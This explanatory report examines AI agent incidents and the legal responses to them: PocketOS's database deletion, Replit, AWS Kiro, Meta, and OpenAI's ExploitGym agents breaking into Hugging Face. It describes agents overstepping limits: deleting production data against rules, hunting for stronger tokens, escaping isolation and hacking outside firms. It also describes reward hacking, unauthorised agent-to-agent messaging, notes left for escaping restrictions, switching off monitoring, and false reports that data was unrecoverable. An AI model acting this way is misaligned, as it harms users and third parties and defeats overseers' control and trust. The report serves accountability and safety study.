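Several limits should have applied to the deletion, and each failed differently.

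The agent's instructions told it never to guess and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Crane says these instructions are consistent with Cursor's standard prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. Like the furniture retailer's £200 limit, they were only text. As written, the second rule also covered only git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and not requests to Railway's API, though any sensible engineer would apply it to databases too.

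Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might destroy a production environment. An investigator would ask whether PocketOS had turned on these guardrails and whether the guardrails checked the agent's command. The agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, so a filter that looked only for dangerous program names would have missed the command.

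Railway already had a suitable control, but only on its website's dashboard. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. Deletions through the API took effect at once. Similarly, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block that its London desk lacked.

Railway prefers agents to connect through its server for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations and short-lived keys. Abdelwahab writes that with this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is true only if the agent cannot find a more powerful key elsewhere on the same computer, and the agent in this case did find one.

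### Alerts, stopping and recovery

Neither account mentions an alert before or during the deletion. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, writes that Crane was watching the agent and could do nothing. Crane's own post does not mention this, but few people could read, understand and cancel a command within nine seconds anyway. The realistic chances to stop the agent came earlier, when PocketOS stored the token and when Railway decided that its API needed no delay.

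Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS's latest usable backup was three months old, because Railway kept the newer ones in the volume that the agent had deleted. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

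Railway had separate disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Cooper restored the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a remaining three-month gap, but Railway says the customer has all its data back.

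The data's recovery reduces the size of any claim. Crane's post, written before the recovery, describes the loss of three months of data, but the eventual loss was about two days of disruption and the cost of the repair work. The backups existed, but PocketOS did not know about them and Railway took two days to use them. A test would have revealed these recovery problems.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that an AI agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season of a TV show, leaving the show unable to air (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

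### Dividing the failures at PocketOS

PocketOS, the deployer, left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says in the company's defence that it used the most expensive model available, gave the model explicit safety rules and followed the vendors' advice. This defence is fair for the token, because Railway had not made clear how powerful it was, but weaker for the backups, given the warning in Railway's documentation.

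Railway, the cloud provider, issued a token with too many permissions and no clear warning, allowed instant deletion through its API and was slow to find its own backups. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay. That account includes both the customer's mistake and Railway's. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) records that deletions through the API now also take 48 hours to become final.

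Anysphere, the vendor of Cursor, sold a product that ran a destructive command nobody had requested. The Deep Dive reported that neither Anysphere nor Anthropic had made a public statement. Crane cites earlier complaints, including a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop. If that is accurate, Anysphere could not easily claim surprise. But without the session record and settings, nobody outside the companies can tell whether Cursor's guardrails failed or were switched off.

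Anthropic, which trained the model that chose to delete the volume, had described this kind of behaviour a month earlier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from Anthropic's internal use, including an agent that hit a login error and searched through files for other tokens. It also warns that an agent may mistake a shared resource for one that belongs only to a test. The agent at PocketOS appears to have done both. Anthropic wrote that it had documented this overeagerness in the report it published with Opus 4.6. This documentation helps Anthropic show that it warned people, but it also shows that the behaviour was foreseeable to Anthropic and to any vendor that built a product on the model.

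Railway's 48-hour delay was probably the easiest fix. It would have made the deletion reversible whatever the cause, including a tired engineer or a thief with the token. Crane wanted a stricter fix, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would stop more mistakes but also interrupt the scripts that companies use to manage their servers at night. A delay lets those scripts run, but it only helps if somebody notices the deletion within two days.

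Railway's quick repair is not an admission of fault. American federal courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence or a defective product, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. An investigator inside a company is not bound by that rule and should ask why the repair was not made sooner.

### Replit, Kiro and Meta

Three other incidents follow a similar pattern. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. In December 2025 a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down after engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate"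 a customer-facing system* summarises the *Financial Times* investigation that revealed this. In March 2026 The Information reported that an internal agent at Meta had posted advice to a staff forum without the approval of the engineer using it.

| | Replit, July 2025 | AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Meta, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Deleted a customer's live database | Reportedly deleted and recreated a system, causing a 13-hour outage | Posted technical advice, which led to staff seeing data they had no right to see |
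| **Missing control** | Separation between test and live databases; an enforced freeze | Narrow permissions; a second person's approval | An enforced approval before posting |
| **Who was blamed** | The customer blamed the agent and partly itself; Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" | Amazon blamed "user error"; staff told the *Financial Times* the outages were foreseeable | Press reports blamed a "rogue" agent; Meta said no user data was mishandled |
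| **What changed** | Separate databases, better recovery, a planning-only mode | Peer review for access to live systems, staff training | None made public |

At Replit, the freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and admits it never imagined the test and live versions would share one database. Replit has since replaced the warnings with a technical limit, so its agent now works on a separate development database and can normally only read a copy of the live one.

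The Kiro outage is the most disputed of the three. Amazon says the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. The outage was limited to one region and one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon also denies the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage.

"User error" and "AI error" can both apply here. Amazon is right that the engineer's permissions were too broad and that this would have been dangerous with any tool. But according to the newspaper's sources, the agent, not the engineer, chose to delete the system, and it used the engineer's permissions to do so. A complete account would include the agent's choice, the broad permissions and the absence of a second approver. It would also identify who configured the permissions, since calling the incident "user error"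 can blame one engineer for somebody else's decision. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory. That is a change to the organisation's process, which suggests that the company did not regard one person's carelessness as the whole problem.

At Meta, the agent's output was only text on a forum. An investigator who looked only for dangerous commands from the agent would have found none, and would have needed to trace its advice to the people who read it. The investigation also needs to explain why staff had permissions that let them see the data, since bad advice from a colleague might have had the same result.

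### Why a confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote it after the event, in answer to an upset customer, with the deletion and the broken rules in front of it. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that models tend to tell users what they want to hear. If Crane had asked whether Railway's confusing design was to blame, the agent might well have agreed with that too.

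Research on smaller and older models shows how far a model's explanation can differ from the process it describes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is correct but which it had not used.

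Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, though still incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints into test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. When the hint was presented as unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

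Models may have some knowledge of their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted concepts directly in models' internal activity, and Claude Opus 4.1 noticed them about 20% of the time. In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to claim the word as its own and invent a reason for it when Lindsey had also planted the matching concept in its earlier internal activity. Later models may do better, but investigators should not assume so.

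An agent's messages can also mislead whoever is judging its actions. In March 2026 Anthropic described an automated check that decides whether to block an agent's commands. The check made worse decisions about overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results than when it read only the user's instructions and the commands. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the way the agent framed its actions influenced the check, so it removed the agent's messages from what the check reads.

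In the Replit case, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. Lemkin recovered the data by hand and told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time. A customer who believed the agent might have given up or overwritten data that was still recoverable.

The agent's reply can still help show which rules it had been given. The agent at PocketOS quoted phrases, such as the rule about git commands, that Gizmodo notes were apparently instructions it had received. If those phrases match PocketOS's settings word for word, the agent had the rules when it wrote the reply, so a configuration error probably did not keep them from reaching it. The session log would have to confirm that the agent also had them before the deletion. The investigator could then conclude that the company had relied on a rule that software did not enforce, without deciding why the agent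 broke it.

Investigators can also check a confession against the log. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The log should show whether it had looked up which environment the volume belonged to, and whether it had opened Railway's documentation. If it had looked up the volume and seen "production", its explanation would be false.

The best way to test a theory about the cause is to recreate the situation with dummy data and run it many times. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 12 of 100 runs when it can find the token, and in none when it cannot. That would be strong evidence that removing the token prevents the deletion, whatever reasons the agent gives. If a clearer rule reduces the deletions from 12 to 3, the wording helps but is not enough. The company needs to test the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the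 time a lawsuit begins.

### Approvals given out of habit

An approval in the log can be as misleading as a confession. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. To measure a reviewer's attention, somebody has to check what the reviewer does when a request is dangerous.

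Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one permission request partway through each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937, or 89%, of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

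These figures come from the vendor, which published them to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so the owner of a real database might have looked more carefully. But low stakes do not easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. The automated check also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions in an earlier test, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

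Some users no longer review permission requests at all. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of the kind that can delete files. An investigator may therefore find no approval for a harmful act because the user clicked "don't ask again" weeks earlier, for a different command. For example, many users had created rules that allow any Python program to run. Such a rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can do almost anything, including delete a database.

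A meaningful review depends first on what the reviewer can see. If Cursor had asked permission at PocketOS, the request might have consisted of a web address, a token and a volume's ID (a string of letters and numbers), with no mention of production. A useful request would have read something like "This permanently deletes the live customer database and its backups", and would have required the reviewer to type the database's name.

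The reviewer also needs to know enough to understand the request and, like the furniture retailer's clerks, needs enough time and the freedom to refuse it. Requiring approval only for the high-stakes acts that IMDA lists would make requests rare enough to stand out. Adding a second reviewer for those acts is sensible, as AWS decided after the Kiro outage.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste or efficiency, but they still show that people read the plans. Plan approval would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent improvised it after hitting a problem, so a company would still need a control at the point of deletion.

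An entry in the furniture retailer's log that reads "approved, 14:32" proves only that somebody clicked. The retailer's approvals would be much better evidence if the log also stored the text the clerk saw, how long it was on screen and how many requests the clerk had already handled that day.

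## What have authorities demanded since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and decided how closely to watch it, so it was both developer and deployer and could not blame a customer's carelessness. State authorities have since demanded OpenAI's records, asked it to stop similar tests and, in California, taken it to court. The authorities mostly ask about OpenAI's safeguards and what its staff knew.

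### A test without the usual safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it uses such evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous hacking. It also left out two protections that its customers get: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's most advanced models at the time, also took part.

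Switching off the filters was defensible, because if a model refuses to hack anything, its developer learns little about what it could do for someone who got round the refusal. But without the filters, OpenAI depended on keeping the agents off the internet and on noticing quickly if they got out. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) that it was not running its reasoning monitors, which check what a model writes while it works, on these evaluations. It already used them on most of its internal coding agents.

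### Decisions to carry on

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the break-in:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI now says that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.
- **27 June.** A security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a shared internal service to send each other messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
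- **5 July.** The agents' heavy use had crashed that service the night before, and responders now found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

On 8 July the agents got past their isolation again and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues.

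The decision of 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but the responders were looking at a hacking test, in which some signs of hacking are normal, and the activity they had traced was inside OpenAI's own network. That excuse was much weaker by 5 July, because the agents had taken over a service meant to supply them with software. OpenAI then closed the route it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of the restart. The SEC criticised Knight Capital for a similarly narrow repair.

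OpenAI also failed to tell the leaders who handled the July outage what other staff knew. It says these leaders were not aware of the agents' message system or its significance, but responders had seen the messages on 27 June and another team had seen them in May.

An even more specific sign came in May, when agents in other training runs used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public. OpenAI has found no link between the later May activity and the July break-in. If its staff knew about the token use at the time, they had reason to see Hugging Face as a possible victim. If they found out only afterwards, OpenAI's monitoring was already missing serious misconduct two months before the attack.

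### Who noticed the break-in

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI, according to the 15 attorneys general. It announced the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged different activity, inside the company's own research systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It published the technical report on 26 August, the same day that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the models' behaviour.

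In its lawsuit, California alleges instead that, by OpenAI's own admission, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The messages between the two companies from 17 to 20 July should show which company realised this first. The answer makes little difference to whether OpenAI monitored the test properly, because the break-in happened at least six days before OpenAI's alert. It could matter more to whether OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests.

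### What OpenAI says went wrong

OpenAI blames both its models and its safeguards. It describes four kinds of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the developer's intent. The first is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. The agents looked for the answers to the test instead of solving it. The other three were continuing when tasks seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals.

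The difficulty of the test made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), some of which may have no solution, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from this group. Most agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

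Some agents wrote down doubts as they worked. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", while others refused to join in. A prosecutor would take great interest in such a note from a human employee who then carried on. OpenAI had software for catching these remarks but had not switched it on, which is more useful for judging the company. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the standard instructions and software from its products could cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 99%.

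These estimates are probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. They could also hurt the company in court as evidence that its own precautions might have prevented the harm. The American rule protecting companies that make later repairs does not always cover their analysis of what went wrong.

OpenAI promised organisational changes and is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

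The new rule will work only if false alarms are fairly rare. Staff who receive dozens a week may start clearing them out of habit, much as users of coding agents approve almost every request. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down evaluations across the company, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested these safeguards.

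### Fifteen attorneys general and 11 kinds of record

The attorneys general sent their letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 3 August, three weeks before the technical report. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of records. Several concern the break-in, including how OpenAI discovered it, which staff knew, and what the company wrote about it internally and in public. Others concern earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents and the company's rules for testing models safely.

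The most damaging category could be concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards. Suppose an engineer had asked in May for reasoning monitors on ExploitGym, and a manager had refused by email because they would slow the test. That email would be much stronger evidence against OpenAI than anything an agent wrote. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, who could tell investigators whether such an email exists.

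A letter puts OpenAI on notice that a lawsuit may follow, so a court could penalise the company for destroying relevant records afterwards. It cannot force OpenAI to change how it works.

The attorneys general argued that OpenAI had ignored warning signs. They cited press reports that an agent had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, apparently for future versions of itself. According to the same reports, monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many evaluations running at once.

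The attorneys general also accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the test environment was isolated. OpenAI says it had tested the environment and that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. An investigator would need to know when OpenAI ran its tests. A successful test in April would prove little about whether the environment was isolated in July, because agents had reached the internet without permission in May.

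The letter's most ambitious request was that OpenAI stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them responsibly. OpenAI had already stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, but this request was broader. Its drawback is that a developer that stops testing for dangerous abilities may release a model without knowing that it has them. The attorneys general also did not specify who would decide whether OpenAI had met their condition.

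### Alabama's subpoena and the FTC

Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed the letter with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. In a press release of 24 August, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". His office is investigating whether the company broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws.

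Consumer protection law doesn't fit this incident well, because the agents attacked another company during a private test and OpenAI wasn't selling the model involved. Alabama would have a better case if it found that OpenAI had told customers something false about how safely it tests its models.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation on 30 September. The inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Ferguson's comparison of agents to tools fits this case badly, because nobody had told these agents to break into Hugging Face.

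The FTC could bring an unfairness or deception claim under section 5. Unfairness would be difficult to show because Hugging Face is a company, not a consumer, and OpenAI might argue that the users whose credentials the agents found could have kept them private. A deception claim would depend on what OpenAI had promised about its testing and whether the promise mattered to its customers.

### California's lawsuit

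On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bonta is a Democrat and the August letter was written only by Republicans, so OpenAI faces pressure from both parties. The 31-page complaint is much more detailed than the letter, partly because OpenAI had published its own account by then. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) quotes Bonta's accusation that the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight".

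The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms. Its main allegations are that OpenAI:

- removed safeguards from models that it knew could behave destructively and deceptively
- tested those models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment
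- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources
- assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight.

Bonta also blames a company culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and he accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. He described the company's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so.

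*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations besides Hugging Face that agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. The earlier cases in the complaint involve the software repository RubyGems, a German site called DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites.

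The figure of 80 does not show how often OpenAI's tests go wrong, because it does not include the total number of tests. The 80 cases may also vary widely in seriousness. But the more of them OpenAI's staff knew about before July, the harder it is for the company to present the Hugging Face attack as a freak event.

#### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

California's first claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include a factory that pollutes a river and a company that blocks a road. Governments have used the claim much more widely in recent decades. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous.

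Public nuisance law is attractive to California because a court can order a company to remove a nuisance before it injures more people. The state does not have to wait for agents to damage a hospital or a power station. The California Attorney General argues in the press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

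OpenAI could reply that the agents harmed one company, which could bring its own lawsuit, and that the tests have stopped. California would answer the first point by saying that the agents also entered the systems of dozens of other organisations. On the second, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If that was still possible after the August promises, a judge might well conclude that the danger remained.

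The lead paint case also shows why Bonta keeps using the word "knowingly". California does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone, but its case will be much stronger if it can show that the company understood the danger. That makes evidence about late May, 27 June and 5 July relevant.

#### Did OpenAI mislead the public?

The second claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement can count as fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it.

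Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A promise to "take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be false. A statement that OpenAI constantly monitored its riskiest tests would be easier to disprove, because the company has since admitted that its reasoning monitors did not cover ExploitGym. OpenAI might answer, correctly, that it had other monitoring tools in place, one of which raised the alarm on 27 June.

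California wants fines of $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the fine would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if it counted each time a consumer saw a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

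California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state complains about. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI never sold the model behind the attack. California could argue that the company saved money by skipping precautions, or that what it learned from the tests helped it build products it did sell.

An injunction could matter more than the money. OpenAI has already promised to make clear who can stop a test, and to pause one when a serious alert remains unexplained, but it can currently change those rules whenever it likes. If a judge wrote them into an order, as a court did with Rite Aid's duties to test its surveillance systems, OpenAI would be in contempt of court for ignoring them.

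A judge would find it harder to write technical requirements, such as how to isolate a test environment, because they could be out of date within months. Rules about who decides, and how quickly, would probably last longer.

The lawsuit is at an early stage. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, and the case could take years. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has brought a separate private lawsuit, which involves questions of hacking law and human intent.

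### A problem that every laboratory has

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the California lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would help develop safety standards for the whole industry.

This is partly true. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents got into outside systems without permission. An order that binds only OpenAI would not stop a competitor from running the same kind of test without monitors. It might also discourage other companies from publishing reports as frank as OpenAI's, since California can use that report's admissions against OpenAI.

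The reply is a weak legal defence. Following common practice did not protect the tugs' owner from liability in *The T.J. Hooper*, and OpenAI is in a worse position because it had already built the missing monitors and used them elsewhere. The reply also makes the attack look more foreseeable. If every major laboratory knew that agents might behave this way, as Anthropic's March report on its own agents suggests, OpenAI should have expected it too.

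### How much the authorities ask about the model

The authorities' questions fall into four groups: the controls OpenAI had, the warnings it received, what it disclosed, and how the models behaved.

| | August letter | Alabama's investigation | California's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controls** | Rules and oversight for evaluations; use of ExploitGym and similar tests | Oversight and safeguards | Missing safeguards, a flawed test environment, gaps in monitoring |
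| **Warnings** | How OpenAI discovered the attack; earlier intrusions; complaints about safeguards | Not mentioned separately | Signs that OpenAI missed or ignored in the weeks before |
| **Disclosure** | Internal reviews and public statements | Possible deception of consumers | Assurances about testing; incomplete answers to subpoenas |
| **Model behaviour** | Four of 11 categories of records | "Rogue AI" mentioned once, with no question about the model's aims | Used to show that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous |

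The August letter's four categories on model behaviour cover the experimental model itself, agents' use of exposed credentials, earlier intrusions, and the notes that an agent apparently left for its successors. Even the request about the notes extends to what OpenAI did when it found them. The attorneys general say the agent wanted to steal an answer key and cheat on its evaluation, but they do not ask OpenAI to prove or disprove that motive.

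California alleges that OpenAI's models fail to follow instructions, cheat, and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta writes that OpenAI is "well aware" that models behave unpredictably and deceptively. He also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If California can prove that OpenAI knew how its models behaved, the state does not need to establish why they behaved that way.

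OpenAI itself focuses much more on the models. Its technical report has about six pages on what it learned about their behaviour from the incident and two on the security lessons. One practical reason is that OpenAI has to train the next model. For example, it is now rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely.

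## When must human intent still be proved?

California can win its lawsuit without proving that anyone at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face. Prosecuting the company for hacking would be much harder, because the main American statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer they have no right to use. Fraud also requires that a person acted dishonestly. In both cases, an agent's written reasoning is useful to a prosecutor mainly as evidence of what the people who read it knew.

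### Intentional access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, contains several offences. The one that best fits the Hugging Face break-in applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Other offences in the Act require an intent to defraud or to cause damage.

Most criminal statutes require only that a person was aware of the facts that made their conduct criminal, as Just Security explains, so the accused does not need to have heard of the Act. Someone who logs in with a password they know is stolen meets this requirement.

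The Department of Justice's charging policy, set out in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of its manual for prosecutors, requires that the accused knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Prosecutors can prove this with evidence of a technical barrier (even one that failed), a message telling the accused to stay out, or the accused's own words and behaviour.

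The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past security measures, and some of them described what they were doing as hacking. If they had been people, evidence of their intent would be easy to find. But OpenAI says its staff did not discover what the agents had done until days after the break-in ended.

The policy is only guidance, and the department could change it, but the word "intentionally" is in the statute. The policy also tells prosecutors not to prosecute good-faith security research. That exemption would not help OpenAI much, even though it was testing its models for a respectable reason. It covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, and who take care to avoid harm, but the agents entered Hugging Face's computers to find the answers to a test.

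Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a charge is possible anyway, because one offence in the Act covers a person who "recklessly causes damage". They say a company might be reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the internet. That conduct can fairly be called reckless, but the offence applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Prosecutors would therefore still have to prove that the access was intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage.

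The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a civil claim proceed over unintended damage from a software update that Porsche had sent to customers' cars. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send its update, whereas OpenAI's staff built an environment that was supposed to keep the agents in.

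In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more investigations, but it does not expand the Act, according to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird.

### If an employee had done it

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm described a thought experiment in which "AI agent" is replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

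Ohm's comparison conveys well how serious the conduct was. But it replaces the software with a person who knew what they were doing, and legally such a person is what is missing. The replacement would also make OpenAI much easier to convict, because under federal law a company is guilty of an employee's crime if the employee committed it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden it. No such rule covers software, and vicarious liability in civil law doesn't cover it either.

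In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that Ohm said autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal statutes that depend on human intent. Ohm thought that negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive practices might already apply, but wanted Congress to clarify liability, including strict liability for the gravest harms.

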